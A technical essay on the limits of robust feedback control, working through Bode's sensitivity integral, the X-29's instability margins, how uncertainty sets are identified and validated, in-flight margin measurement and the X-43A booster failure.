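The bound holds with equality only if |S| is constant over the band, and then feedback suppresses disturbances at no frequency. The bound is approximate because the loop gain above Ω is small but not zero. With p = 6 and Ω = 40 radians per second, πp is 18.8. If |L| is 0.1 at Ω and falls as 1/ω² above it, frequencies above Ω can account for at most about 4 of the 18.8. This lowers the bound from 1.60 to 1.45.

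Balancing a stick on a hand shows the effect of the exponential in the bound. A stick of length ℓ with its mass at the top has an unstable pole at √(g/ℓ), and Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at about 2 Hz, or 12.6 radians per second. The bound is 2.2 for a one-metre stick and 7.6 for a 15-centimetre stick. With the shorter stick, L passes within about 0.13 of −1 however skilled the person is, so a small error in the response makes the stick fall. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) uses the same task to teach the effects of unstable poles, zeros, delays and noise. Readers can check these effects with an extensible pointer.

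### The X-29

Stein's main example is the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that first flew in 1984. Its designers wanted it to be slightly unstable at supersonic speed, for efficiency. But its centre of lift moves forward when it slows to subsonic speed, which made it severely unstable, with a pole as high as +6 radians per second. A small pitch error then doubles in about 0.12 seconds, and flying the aircraft by hand would be like balancing a one-foot stick.

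To find Ω, Stein went through the hardware:

| Part of the loop | Approximate usable range, radians per second |
|---|---|
| Motion sensors | 120 |
| Airflow over the control surfaces | 100 |
| Hydraulic actuators, for small signals | 70 |
| Fuselage, before it starts to bend | 40 |
| Flight computers | 30–40 |

He took Ω = 40, which makes the bound exp(6π/40) = 1.60. To turn this into a phase margin, suppose |S| is 1.60 across the whole band. At the frequency where |L| = 1, L lies on the unit circle at a distance 1/1.60 = 0.624 from −1. Two points on that circle separated by an angle φ are 2 sin(φ/2) apart, so the phase margin is 36.4°.

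That controller would hold off no disturbances at all, so Stein's own calculation asks for more. He let |S| rise in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁ = 3 radians per second, then stay flat up to Ω. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, works through the integral for this shape and gets

peak |S| = exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ω).

For the X-29, this simple bound is 1.73 (Stein gives about 1.75). Stein then built a realizable loop with roughly this shape and could get a phase margin of at most 35°, short of the required 45°. Several design teams had argued for years over who was making a mistake, but the aircraft could barely be controlled to specification with the hardware it had. It flew with a special exemption, and engineers tracked its margins in flight. Stein's rule of thumb is that Ω should be at least ten times the unstable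 pole. At a ratio of ten, the simple bound falls to 1.37 and the corresponding phase margin rises to 43°.

A design can exceed these phase margins because the integral forces L close to −1 at some frequency, but not necessarily the one where engineers measure phase margin. Grauer of NASA examined six detailed linear models of the X-29, one of which has a sensitivity peak of 1.8 but a phase margin of 45° and gain margins of more than 8 dB in both directions. The integral instead limits tolerance of combined gain and phase errors, as measured by the disk margin with σ = 1.

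Grauer also disputes where the figure of 40 radians per second came from. According to NASA's documents, the X-29's first bending modes began near 70 radians per second, and its computers sampled fast enough not to limit the bandwidth. The limiting component was an actuator with a pole at 20.2 radians per second. In the model Grauer analyzed, the effective bandwidth was about 25 radians per second with the basic controller and fell to about 16 once he included the sensor and filters. Adding a lead network, which advances the phase, then raised it to about 40. This evidence counts against Stein's claim that available bandwidth is a property of the hardware that no control design can alter.

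Grauer confirmed the integral numerically on a model with its pole at 3.05, getting π times that value. But the bound also depends on the engineer's estimate of Ω. If the designers had taken Ω = 20 from the actuator, they would have computed a minimum peak of 2.26 for a pole of 5.18, but Grauer's model of the backup controller at that pole has a peak of only 2.0. With Ω = 40, the computed minimum is too low instead. It is 1.5 for the normal controller at a pole of 5.12, where the model's peak is 2.7. Grauer had the same problem with NASA's newer X-59, where an estimate of Ω from the hardware made the achievable robustness look better than it was. He concludes that the method gives insight but is too imprecise to design with.

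### Every certificate reflects a choice

Bode's integral can also be read as a budget for model error. With σ = 1, the disk margin's δ is the model's error as a fraction of the real plant's response, and the smallest destabilizing δ at frequency ω has size m(ω) = 1/|S(jω)|. Since ln m = −ln|S|,

∫₀^∞ ln m(ω) dω = −π Σ Re(pᵢ).

The right-hand side depends on the controller only through any unstable poles the controller has, and these make the total worse. Designing a controller therefore moves tolerance from one frequency to another.

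Take p = 6 and Ω = 40 again, and ignore the small contribution from above Ω. One idealized controller spreads the required total of 18.8 evenly over the band and tolerates errors of up to 62 per cent at every frequency in it. A second, designed with structural bending in mind, tolerates errors of up to 90 per cent between 20 and 40 radians per second. That range accounts for only 2.1 of the 18.8, so the other 16.7 falls on the frequencies below 20, where tolerance drops to 43 per cent. Both controllers can have valid certificates. Their uncertainty sets overlap, but neither contains the other, and no controller can tolerate every error in both.

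Improving performance also reduces how much model error a controller can tolerate. In Stein's formula, raising Ω₁ from 3 to 10 radians per second for better tracking and gust rejection raises the sensitivity peak from 1.73 to 2.06. Mansur and colleagues compared two helicopter designs that show this kind of trade-off.

When a computer does the design, the engineer chooses where to put the amplification by setting weights, sometimes without noticing. Stein complains that, because of their optimization tools, the X-29 teams didn't see the difficulty until late in the project. In his experience, many unpleasant surprises happen because a tool has put the amplification at frequencies where the hardware can't support it. Large commands make this more likely, because actuator rate limits then reduce Ω.

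### Whether nonlinear controllers escape

Bode's integral assumes a linear, time-invariant loop, so it does not apply directly to a neural policy. But a smooth network with fixed weights behaves almost linearly for small signals near an operating point, and the integral applies to the linearized loop if that loop is stable and its gain rolls off fast enough. A neural policy could avoid this constraint only by operating with large signals, switching abruptly or changing over time.

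Khargonekar, Georgiou and Pascoal (1987), in *On the robust stability of linear time-invariant plants with unstructured uncertainty*, considered a linear nominal plant with an important class of model errors, those of which the designer knows only the size. They proved, under what they call a "rather weak assumption", that if no linear time-invariant controller stabilizes the whole family of possible plants, no nonlinear or time-varying controller does either. Poolla and Ting (1987), in *Nonlinear time-varying controllers for robust stabilization*, reached the same conclusion for a similar class and noted that adaptive control therefore has no advantage there. A neural policy is one of the nonlinear controllers these theorems cover. The theorems bear on the situation Stein describes because his available bandwidth ends where errors of this unstructured kind approach 100 per cent.

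The conclusion changes when the designer knows more about the error. Schmid's *Limitations of nonlinear periodic sampled-data control for robust stabilization* cites a 1985 result that, for discrete-time plants, time-varying linear controllers can achieve better gain and phase margins than any fixed linear controller. An unknown but constant gain is a highly structured error, which a varying controller can exploit. Schmid shows that varying the controller doesn't help against unstructured errors and can hurt. The proof averages a periodic controller over its cycle to get a time-invariant one that tolerates errors at least as large. It assumes a linear plant and a closed loop in which the effect of past inputs fades.

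Other limits hold without assuming linearity, such as the limit on disturbance rejection in Fang and Zhu's (2019) *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*. It applies to any causal plant and any causal controller, and Fang and Zhu explicitly include deep learning and reinforcement learning. The result assumes that the loop has at least one step of delay and that the disturbance is independent of the initial state. The controller's correction then depends only on past disturbances, so it cannot cancel the part of the current disturbance that they do not predict. For independent Gaussian disturbances with standard deviation σ, the root-mean-square error cannot be less than σ. This limit applies to neural policies, but it has no term for an unstable pole and gives no stability margin.

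Other results extend Bode's integral more directly. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) credits Zang and Iglesias with a nonlinear extension in 2003, and Yu and Mehta with Bode-like integrals for nonlinear systems in 2010. Another version, in *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015), reduces to Bode's formula if the plant is linear with only unstable poles, the noise is stationary and Gaussian, and the control policy is time-invariant. These extensions rely on entropy, a measure of a signal's randomness, and don't by themselves yield a bound like exp(πp/Ω) on how much model error a neural policy can tolerate.

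Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, do address model error, for a very simple plant:

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1).

The only thing known about the function f is a limit on its steepness over long distances, and the noise w is bounded. The controller may be any function of everything observed so far, so it could be a network that keeps learning as it runs. If the steepness limit is below 3/2 + √2, about 2.91, a single feedback law stabilizes every such plant. It estimates f at the current output from the value of f at the closest past output. If the steepness limit is 3/2 + √2 or higher, every feedback law fails on some f. If f were known, u = −f(y) would cancel it and leave only the noise, so the threshold exists only because the plant is unknown.

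Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* gives a related limit for a continuous first-order plant controlled by a computer that samples at fixed intervals. No control law can stabilize every plant in the class if the steepness multiplied by the sampling interval exceeds 7.53. A stabilizing law exists if the product is below log 4, about 1.39, and the range between was an open question when Guo wrote. Both results are for plants with a single state, so they show that learning controllers have limits but don't establish the limit for an aircraft.

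In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a reinforcement-learning policy to balance a simulated one-metre pole on a cart using observations of only one point on the pole. Lowering that point brings an unstable zero closer to the unstable pole, which raises the minimum amplification of sensor noise. They cite lower bounds on this amplification for nonlinear controllers of linear plants, and the simulated pole is nearly linear at small angles. With perfect measurements, the policy succeeded in every trial when the point was at 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8 metres, and in none at 0.7. The success rate of a robust linear controller, designed from a model fitted to data, fell from 76 per cent at 1.0 metres to 26 per cent at 0.8 and zero at 0.7.

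The trend fits the theory, but the bound does not explain the sudden collapse. The bound rises only from about 2.9 to 3.9 between 0.8 and 0.7 metres, and those trials had no sensor noise to amplify. Xu and colleagues conjecture that on the harder versions of the task, only a nearly optimal policy earns a useful reward signal. If so, the policy failed because it could not learn the task, and a controller that solves it may still exist.

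## How the assumed range of model error is chosen and checked

No controller can tolerate every model error, so the engineer has to choose which errors a certificate will cover. Measurements inform that choice, but every way of turning them into an uncertainty set also depends on an assumption that the engineer cannot test with those measurements.

### Fitting the nominal model

Some nominal models, like the 386-state model of the EXL-50U tokamak, come from physics. Others come from *system identification*, or estimating a model from measured inputs and outputs. The engineer feeds the plant a varied input, such as a sweep through a range of frequencies, and records the output. The engineer also picks a model structure, for example a transfer function with two poles and unknown coefficients. A computer then finds the coefficients that make the model's predictions best match the recorded output,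 usually by minimizing the sum of squared errors.

If the plant really has that structure and the noise is unrelated to the input, the coefficients approach their true values as the record gets longer. Real plants are nearly always more complicated, and then the fit settles on a compromise. When the model predicts the output from the input alone, a long record leads to the model G that minimizes

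∫ |G₀(jω) − G(jω)|² Φ(ω) dω,

where G₀ is the plant's actual frequency response and Φ(ω) is the power of the input at frequency ω. The fit is therefore best where the experiment put its energy and where the plant responds strongly, which for most machines means low frequencies. A longer record does not help, because it only pins down the same compromise more exactly.

The engineer still has to bound the mismatch that remains after the fit. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, complained that the most popular identification methods treated all of this mismatch as noise added to the output. Robust control needs a bound on errors in the plant as well, because they can make a stable loop unstable, while added noise can only disturb it.

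### Measuring many copies of the plant

Hard disk drives allow the most direct kind of bound on model error, because a factory makes many of them. Seiler and colleagues plot the measured frequency responses of many Seagate drives beside the single low-order model that engineers used for design. The model follows the data up to 2 or 3 radians per second, on a frequency axis that Seagate rescaled for commercial reasons. Above that, the drives differ from the model in both gain and phase, so the usual 45° phase margin isn't enough for a controller with a higher bandwidth.

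An engineer can build a weighted uncertainty set P₀(1 + WΔ) directly from data like these. For each drive Pᵢ, the engineer computes the relative error |Pᵢ(jω)/P₀(jω) − 1| at each measured frequency, then chooses a weight W whose magnitude at each of those frequencies exceeds the errors of all the drives. The set then covers every drive on the test bench at the measured frequencies.

Customers, however, get drives that weren't tested. Suppose the engineer fixes the shape of W before looking at the data and then scales it up until it just covers all N test drives. If the next drive comes from the same population, each of the N + 1 drives is equally likely to be the one that needs the largest W, so the chance that the new drive falls outside the set is at most 1/(N + 1). With 99 test drives that is 1 per cent, so a manufacturer that ships a million drives should expect up to 10,000 of them to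 fall outside it. The certificate doesn't cover those drives, though they may well be stable.

The engineer has to assume, without testing it, that the shipped drives come from the same population as the measured ones. Measurements on new drives at room temperature cannot show how next year's batch will behave, or how these drives will behave after five years in a hot server. The engineer also has to assume that the response doesn't change sharply between the measured frequencies, where a very lightly damped resonance could be missed.

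### Assuming a limit on the noise

When there are no similar machines to measure, as with a new rocket or a tokamak, one alternative is to assume a hard limit on the disturbances and keep every model that could have produced the data with disturbances within that limit.

Take a plant with one state,

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where a is unknown and the engineer assumes that the disturbance w never exceeds 0.1 in size. In one trial, the state starts at 1, the input is 0 and the next state is 1.25. This puts a between 1.15 and 1.35. In another trial, the state starts at 2, the input is −2 and the next state is 0.34, which puts a between 1.12 and 1.22. Only values from 1.15 to 1.22 are consistent with both trials. The feedback law u = −kx turns the plant into x(t+1) = (a − k)x(t) + w(t), which is stable if a − k lies between −1 and 1. Any k between 0.22 and 2.15 therefore stabilizes every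 plant in the set.

*Controller design for robust invariance from noisy data* (2020) applies this idea to plants with many states. It characterizes all the matrices compatible with a finite record and an assumed disturbance bound, then searches for one linear feedback law that keeps the state inside a chosen region for all of them. This is an example of *data-driven robust control*, in which the designer goes from the record to a certified controller without first choosing a nominal model.

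The certificate depends on the assumed disturbance bound. If the bound is too small, fewer plant models fit the data, so the estimate can look precise when it is wrong. In the one-state example, suppose that a is really 1.2, so the two disturbances were 0.05 and −0.06. An engineer who assumed a bound of 0.05 would find no value of a that fits both trials, and would know that something was wrong. An engineer who assumed 0.055 would find that values from 1.195 to 1.1975 fit both trials, but this narrow range excludes the true value.

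Noise in the sensors adds another complication. If the engineer sees only x̂ = x + v, where v is the measurement error, the record obeys

x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + v(t+1) − A v(t).

The error terms now depend on A, which is part of the unknown plant. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (2026) therefore enlarges the assumed noise set. The enlargement has to be a certified upper bound on a gain that depends on the true A, so the engineer must justify one more quantity before using the data to narrow down the plant.

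### Assuming a distribution for the noise

Statistical methods replace the hard limit with a probability distribution. Suppose the disturbance in the one-state plant is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The engineer runs N separate trials, each starting at x = 1 with the input switched off, and averages the next states to get an estimate â. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|â − a| ≤ σ √(2 ln(2/δ) / N).

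For σ = 0.1, N = 100 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.027. This is a *finite-sample bound*, because it holds for the actual number of trials. The classical confidence regions of system identification are generally exact only as the record length tends to infinity. For a linear model with n states and m inputs, finite-sample bounds are typically proportional to √((n + m)/N), with further factors for the noise and for how thoroughly the input excites the plant. If a controller is designed to be robust over the whole confidence region, its certificate holds with 95 per cent probability.

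All of this assumes that the plant has the same form as the model. Suppose that a is 1.2 and the engineer chooses k = 1.2, which cancels the plant's growth completely in the model. If the real actuator responds one step late, the closed loop is

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − 1.2 x(t−1) + w(t),

and its oscillations grow by about 9.5 per cent per step. The interval for a was correct, and a million more trials would have made it narrower. They would not have revealed the delay, because the input was off in every one of them. A better experiment would vary the input and find the delay, but it could still miss an effect that appears only under other conditions.

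### Friction that appeared only when the engines fired

NASA's Space Launch System had an effect of this kind, friction in the engine joints. The rocket steers by swivelling its engines, and the four on its core stage are moved by eight actuators of a type that flew on the Space Shuttle. *Flight Performance and Stability of Space Launch System Core Stage Thrust Vector Control* (Wall, Russell and colleagues, 2023) explains that the linear models for flight-control analysis left out this friction. Engineers had long assumed that it was negligible in flight because they believed vibration shook the joints free.

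Tests with the engines off agreed with that assumption. When engineers fired the engines on the test stand and swivelled them, the loaded joints showed noticeable friction. The structure also appeared much stiffer than with the engines off, and the command electronics turned out to lose about 1 dB of gain. The steering system failed its response specifications whether the engines were on or off. The contractor had initially planned to use only the inherited linear models for verification, and the firing tests took place because the flight-control team had argued for them early on.

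The engineers then set the range of error by judgement. They analysed the rocket with several candidate friction laws, the lower of the two stiffness values and the reduced electronic gain. Simulations near the edges of this range produced a *limit cycle*, a small self-sustaining oscillation, but those with the most probable models did not. NASA established that such an oscillation would do no significant harm and accepted the risk. On the first flight, Artemis I, the engine commands stayed close to the nominal predictions, and the telemetry showed no clearly organized limit cycle.

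The flight supports the models near the middle of the range but hardly tests those at the edges. Judgement of this kind depends on a complete list of effects, but the list left out friction until the firing tests.

### Data can refute an uncertainty set but not confirm it

Once engineers have a set of possible plants, they can test it against further data. Smith and Doyle check whether some plant in the set, together with some noise within the assumed limit, would have produced exactly the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs. If no such combination exists, the data refute the set.

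For one loop at one frequency, the model might be

y = P₀(1 + WΔ)u + Dd, with |Δ| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 1,

where D is the largest noise the engineer allows. The mismatch y − P₀u can be as large as |P₀Wu| + |D|, and anything larger refutes the set. Models with several inputs and several sources of error are harder to test, but Smith and Doyle show that for a large class of them a computer can do it by solving a quadratic optimization problem. The test requires no assumption that the real plant is linear, because it checks only whether the model can reproduce the record.

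The next experiment may refute a set that is consistent with every experiment so far. Smith and Doyle call the term "model validation" misleading because it is "never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it".

The data also don't determine how much of a mismatch to attribute to noise and how much to error in the plant model. Suppose the nominal model predicts an output of 1 and the measured output is 1.3. Both W = 0.3 with D = 0 and W = 0 with D = 0.3 explain the measurement. The first choice requires the controller to tolerate a 30 per cent error in the plant, while the second treats the nominal model as perfect, so any controller that stabilizes it will do. Doubling the input can help separate the two effects, because an error in a linear plant would then produce a mismatch of 0.6 while the noise would stay within 0.3. Engineers run many experiments for this purpose, but Smith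 and Doyle regarded the general problem as poorly posed and knew of no systematic theory for choosing the bounds.

Kameshwar Poolla and colleagues extended the test to records sampled in time in 1994. A record of two samples shows that the result can depend on whether the set allows Δ to change over time. Suppose the signal entering Δ is (1, 1) and the signal leaving it is (0.8, −0.8). If Δ does not change over time, its immediate response to a unit pulse must be 0.8 and its response one step later must be −1.6. No system whose gain is at most 1 can have a response of −1.6, so the record rules out the set. If Δ may change over time, it can multiply the first sample by 0.8 and then output −0.4 times the sum of both samples. This reproduces the record with a gain of 0.92, so the record does not rule out the larger set.

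When data contradict an assumed uncertainty set, an engineer can repair the set by allowing more noise, a larger error or a different kind of error, and the data do not determine which repair is right. A larger set leaves less room for performance, so a designer has a reason to prefer the smallest set that the data have not yet contradicted. Control theorists call finding such sets *unfalsification*, and recent work includes *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (2025). *Probabilistic Model Validation for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2014) gives a degree of validity instead of a yes-or-no result, and its guarantee is also probabilistic.

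Smith and Doyle suggest repeating the test while a machine runs. A gradual rise in the error needed to explain the data may mean wear, and a sudden jump may mean a fault. Tech Briefs describes a related NASA method for flexible aircraft, which uses model validation to estimate the size of the uncertainty from flight data and then computes a margin with μ. That margin is the worst case with respect to the flight data, so it does not cover anything the aircraft did not do during those flights.

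### Why a good open-loop fit can mislead

Comparing the outputs of the plant and the model, run side by side without feedback, is the wrong test of a model for control, as two pairs of plants show. Both examples use *unity feedback*, a controller that subtracts the output from the command and feeds the difference to the plant unchanged.

The first pair is

P₁ = 100/(s + 1) and P₂ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²).

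P₂ is P₁ followed by two 25-millisecond lags. Without feedback, both outputs rise smoothly to 100 after a step input, and the two curves never differ by more than 4.5 per cent of that value. Most engineers would accept P₁ as a model of P₂.

With unity feedback, P₁ becomes 100/(s + 101), which is stable and fast. The closed-loop poles of P₂ are the roots of

s³ + 81s² + 1680s + 161,600 = 0.

For stability, the product 81 × 1680 would have to exceed 161,600, but it is only 136,080. Two of the roots are at 1.46 ± 43.9j, so the loop oscillates about seven times a second and the oscillation doubles in size roughly every half second. The loop is unstable because its gain is so high that it is still 1.19 at around 41 radians per second, where the lags bring the phase to −180°. The relative error of the model P₁ is about 5 per cent at 1 radian per second and 112 per cent at 41. A step response hardly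 shows the error at 41 radians per second, because the plant barely responds at such high frequencies.

The second pair is P₁ and P₃ = 100/(s − 1). Without feedback, five seconds after a unit step, the output of P₁ is 99 and that of P₃ is about 14,700 and still growing. With unity feedback, the plants become 100/(s + 101) and 100/(s + 99), which differ by about 2 per cent. Yet the set P₀(1 + WΔ) built around P₁ can't contain P₃, because a stable Δ can't add an unstable pole.

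*Identification and Validation for Robust Control*, by Gevers, Bombois and colleagues, concludes that assessing a model's quality requires considering its purpose. If the model will be used to design a controller, the validation experiment must reveal the behaviour that will matter in closed loop.

### The gap metric

Lanzon, Engelken and colleagues describe a family of distance measures that sort the two pairs correctly, including the *gap metric* and the later ν-gap. These measures compare plants by the differences that make their closed loops behave differently.

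The idea is easiest to see for a plant that only multiplies its input by a number p. All its possible input–output pairs lie on a line of slope p. The gap between two such plants is the sine of the angle between their lines,

|p₁ − p₂| / √((1 + p₁²)(1 + p₂²)).

The responses of P₁ and P₃ to a constant input are lines with slopes of 100 and −100. Both lines are nearly vertical, so the angle between them is only about 1.1° and the gap is 0.02. In both, a tiny input accompanies a large output, which is what matters most for feedback control.

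The ν-gap is the largest value this formula gives over all frequencies when applied to the two plants' frequency responses. It also has a condition that compares the plants' unstable poles with how their frequency responses wind around each other. If the condition fails, the distance is set to 1, the maximum. P₁ and P₃ satisfy the condition and are 0.02 apart. P₁ and P₂ are 0.89 apart, with the largest difference near 66 radians per second.

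The distance comes with a matching stability margin,

b = min |1 + PK| / √((1 + |P|²)(1 + |K|²)),

where the minimum is over frequency. A controller K with margin b on one plant also stabilizes every plant closer to it than b. For P₁ with unity feedback, b is 0.71. The theorem therefore guarantees that the same controller stabilizes P₃, and it makes no promise about P₂. The ν-gap is also no more cautious than it has to be. If two plants are further apart than some value β, and if any controller has a margin above β on the first plant, then at least one such controller fails on the second.

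Even this distance depends on how the engineer scales the signals. If the feedback gain is 0.01 instead of 1, the loop around P₁ is still stable, but the closed-loop pole of P₃ moves to s = 0, the edge of instability. Dividing both plants by 100 to account for the weaker feedback raises the distance between them from 0.02 to 1. Engineers therefore scale the plant with weights that reflect the intended design before they compute the distance. They also need a bound on the distance to the real plant. They know that plant only through data, so they must still assume that the bound covers it.

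### Measuring the margin on the running machine

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty if they can measure the margin with the real plant in the loop. They then need no model order, fitted coefficients or noise bound of the kind that the set-based methods require.

The procedure begins with the loop closed and stable. An engineer adds a known test signal r to the command on its way to the actuator. Let x be the signal that comes back around the loop and e = r − x the total that goes to the actuator. Since x = Le, the response from r to x is

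X = L/(1 + L), and therefore L = X/(1 − X).

The engineer sweeps r through the frequencies of interest, computes X from the recordings and solves for L, which gives the gain, phase and disk margins.

The measurement doesn't work without the test signal r, because e would then always equal −x, and dividing one recording by the other would give −1 at every frequency, whatever the loop was doing. Correlating x with r also tends to average out gusts and sensor noise unrelated to r.

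With this formula, a small relative error in X becomes a relative error in L that is |1 + L| times as large. The estimate of L is therefore most accurate where L passes close to −1 and |1 + L| is small, which is where the margin is determined. Where L = 20, a 5 per cent error in X becomes an error of about 105 per cent in L, but a precise value matters little there.

### Predicted and measured margins on the X-29

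NASA used this method extensively on the X-29, the unstable aircraft in Stein's calculation. *Dynamic stability and handling qualities tests on a highly augmented, statically unstable airplane* (Gera and Bosworth, 1987) reported that ground computers could recover the aircraft's open-loop frequency response from telemetry, although the aircraft could never fly with the loop open.

*Flight-Determined Stability Analysis of Multiple-Input-Multiple-Output Control Systems* (Burken, 1992) applied the method to the roll and yaw controls together. With two loops, L and X are 2 × 2 matrices, and the formula becomes L = X(I − X)⁻¹. At Mach 0.7 and 30,000 feet, the pilot steadied the aircraft and a ground computer sent a 45-second sweep from 40 down to 0.1 radians per second into the roll command. The pilot then re-established the flight condition, and the computer repeated the sweep in yaw. Pilots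 could not make these inputs themselves because the control system linked the ailerons and rudder and did not let pilots move them independently.

Burken's measure of robustness is the smallest singular value of I + L. For a single loop, its lowest value over frequency is the disk margin with σ = 1. In flight, the minimum was 0.72, at 8 radians per second. This value guarantees stability if the gain in both paths changes together by between −4.8 and 11.5 dB, or if the phase in both changes by up to 41°. The more conservative of two model-based calculations had predicted 0.65, equivalent to −4 to 8.5 dB. The other, which accounted for the structure of the errors as μ does, came close to the measured value. Burken also repeated the sweeps with one feedback gain at 80 and 120 per cent of normal, and the change in margin was visible in the measurements each time.

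Predictions for the pitch loop were less reliable. *Preliminary Flight Assessment of the X-29A Advanced Technology Demonstrator* (Hicks and Matheny, 1987) describes how engineers computed the loop's gain and phase margins almost in real time while pilots moved step by step to new speeds and altitudes. In most conditions the margins stayed above the required minimums, but below 20,000 feet near the speed of sound, both measured margins dropped unexpectedly. The engineers changed the loop gains and the programme continued.

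Flight data later explained the loss. The pitch controls were less effective than predicted below Mach 0.9 and more effective above Mach 0.95, and the aircraft was generally less unstable than predicted. The three control surfaces moved in unison, so the engineers could not work out how much each contributed. They could not determine the pitch damping at all. The engineers could measure the margin without knowing any of these quantities because it depended only on their combined effect around the loop, so the measurement gave a warning that a parameter-by-parameter comparison might have missed.

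Bosworth and Cox (1989), in *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft*, report a more troubling case, in which the phase margin in flight was significantly smaller than the model predicted. They had chosen new feedback gains to quicken the pitch response, and the gains doubled the aircraft's pitch acceleration and pleased pilots. The model was a fiftieth-order linear one that they had checked against flight data. They had also required design margins of at least 6 dB and 40° and tested the result extensively in a nonlinear simulation.

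Bosworth and Cox suspect that the actuator of a small flap at the rear of the aircraft was reaching its maximum speed. The effect on each of the three feedback signals was small enough to look unimportant, but it changed the phase margin a great deal. They attribute this to the way the signals add up. If signals of size 10 and 9 oppose each other, a 3 per cent error in each can change their difference of 1 by as much as 0.57. The engineers had seen this rate limiting before, at other flight conditions with the old gains, but had not fully understood it. The model had matched the data well enough for the controller then in use, but the effect it neglected mattered with the new controller.

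The margin calculation uses only recorded signals, so it works for any smooth controller whose loop responds almost linearly to the sweep. An engineer could use it to measure a neural policy's margin as well as a classical controller's.

### Where direct measurement stops

Each sweep gives the margin at one operating point. Burken's result holds for Mach 0.7 and 30,000 feet with one set of gains and one loading of the aircraft. Engineers have to assume that the margin changes gradually between test points, and they have to extrapolate beyond them. The X-29 team measured how strongly the ailerons turned the aircraft's nose at high subsonic speeds and found about twice the predicted effect. Extrapolating this to supersonic flight, they expected a roll to cause a pitch disturbance of more than 3 g, above the temporary load limit. The actual disturbance was 1.5 g, because the effect fell back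 towards the original prediction. The extrapolation overestimated the disturbance, but the subsonic data could not rule out an underestimate.

The sweep also covers a limited range of frequencies. Burken discarded the results below 0.9 radians per second because 45 seconds was too short to include enough cycles at those frequencies. The upper limit was 40 radians per second, below the first bending modes, which Grauer found in NASA's documents at about 70 radians per second. The X-29 programme had to track the structural vibrations separately.

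A sweep at a single amplitude would miss effects that appear at larger or smaller amplitudes. A small test signal does not reveal the extra lag that actuator rate limits cause in large manoeuvres. Friction, by contrast, matters more when signals are small. In the analysis by Wall and colleagues, as commands to the Space Launch System's engines get smaller, friction reduces the gain further and adds more lag, until the structure flexes and the engine does not move at all.

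The most serious limit is that the loop must already be running and stable before it can be measured. NASA could expand the X-29's range of flight conditions gradually, over 84 flights in about two years, measuring at each step, but a rocket passes through most of its operating points once, in a few minutes. The Space Launch System applied test inputs on its first flight, but the results came too late to help that flight. Ground tests and simulations with real flight computers can check parts of the loop beforehand, but the first flight still depends on a model of the complete vehicle, as it did for the X-43A, whose models were wrong.

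## Flight failures traced to wrong models of the vehicle

The X-43A was a 12-foot unpiloted aircraft that NASA built to test a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic stream of air. A scramjet cannot start from rest, so a B-52 bomber carried the aircraft up on the nose of a rocket booster, which was meant to take it to Mach 7. The booster was a modified first stage of Pegasus, an air-launched satellite rocket already in service. On the first of three planned flights, on 2 June 2001, the booster's control loop became unstable and the scramjet never ran.

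### Two seconds from the first oscillation to break-up

The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003) gives the sequence of events. The booster's motor lit 5.2 seconds after the B-52 released it, and at 8 seconds the vehicle began to pitch up into its climb. An inertial unit measured the motion, an autopilot turned the measurements into commands, and electric actuators moved a rudder and two other tail fins, called elevons, which rolled the vehicle when turned in opposite directions. At about 11.5 seconds the vehicle began to rock from side to side 2.5 times a second, and the swings grew.

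The growing oscillation had time for fewer than four cycles. It pushed the rudder to larger angles, and so to larger air loads, than anyone had predicted, and at 13.0 seconds the rudder's actuator reached its current limit and stalled. Without yaw control, the vehicle slewed more than 8 degrees sideways. At 13.5 seconds the right elevon broke off, soon followed by the other elevon, the rudder and the wing. Range controllers ended the flight at 48.6 seconds.

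The roll had been diverging for a second and a half before the actuator stalled, and the board attributes the divergence mainly to excessive gain in the control system. The loss therefore began with the kind of error that a gain margin is supposed to cover, although the stall itself was a case of saturation, which linear margins do not account for.

### A familiar booster on an unfamiliar trajectory

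Pegasus normally drops from 40,000 feet at Mach 0.8. Launched that way, its first stage would have carried the X-43A well past Mach 7. Marshall, Corpening and Sherrill, in *A Chief Engineer's View of the NASA X-43A Scramjet Flight Test*, explain that the project chose to launch from 24,000 feet at Mach 0.5 to use up the extra energy. (The board gives a different reason, the limit on how much weight the B-52 could carry.)

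The lower path put the booster in much denser air. Aerodynamic forces are proportional to the *dynamic pressure*, ½ρv², where ρ is the air density and v the speed. At Mach 1 the dynamic pressure was 650 pounds per square foot, against about 300 on a typical Pegasus flight. If the aerodynamic coefficients stay the same, a given fin deflection then produces about 2.2 times the rolling moment, which raises the gain of that part of the loop by 6.7 dB. An autopilot can compensate by lowering its own gain, but only as accurately as the model describes the vehicle at the higher pressure.

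*Learning from Experience*, by the project's historian, Peebles, describes how the project came to trust the model. Engineers had considered removing some propellant and launching at the usual height and speed, but rejected this because it would amount to a second research programme and put the first at risk. Managers decided to rely on existing Pegasus data wherever they could. For the new configuration, engineers fitted the existing Pegasus wind-tunnel model with an X-43A, ran a limited set of tests and filled in the values between them by linear interpolation. The tests showed no problem with the lower, slower launch. But aerodynamic coefficients change sharply near Mach 1, and a straight line between two test points can miss a peak.

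The same engineers tested the separation of the X-43A from its booster far more thoroughly, because nobody had separated two such vehicles at such high dynamic pressure. They used several wind tunnels, several computer codes and a full-scale ground test with a real airframe. Separation worked on both flights that reached it. According to Peebles, the testing differed because separation seemed exotic, while the booster seemed proven.

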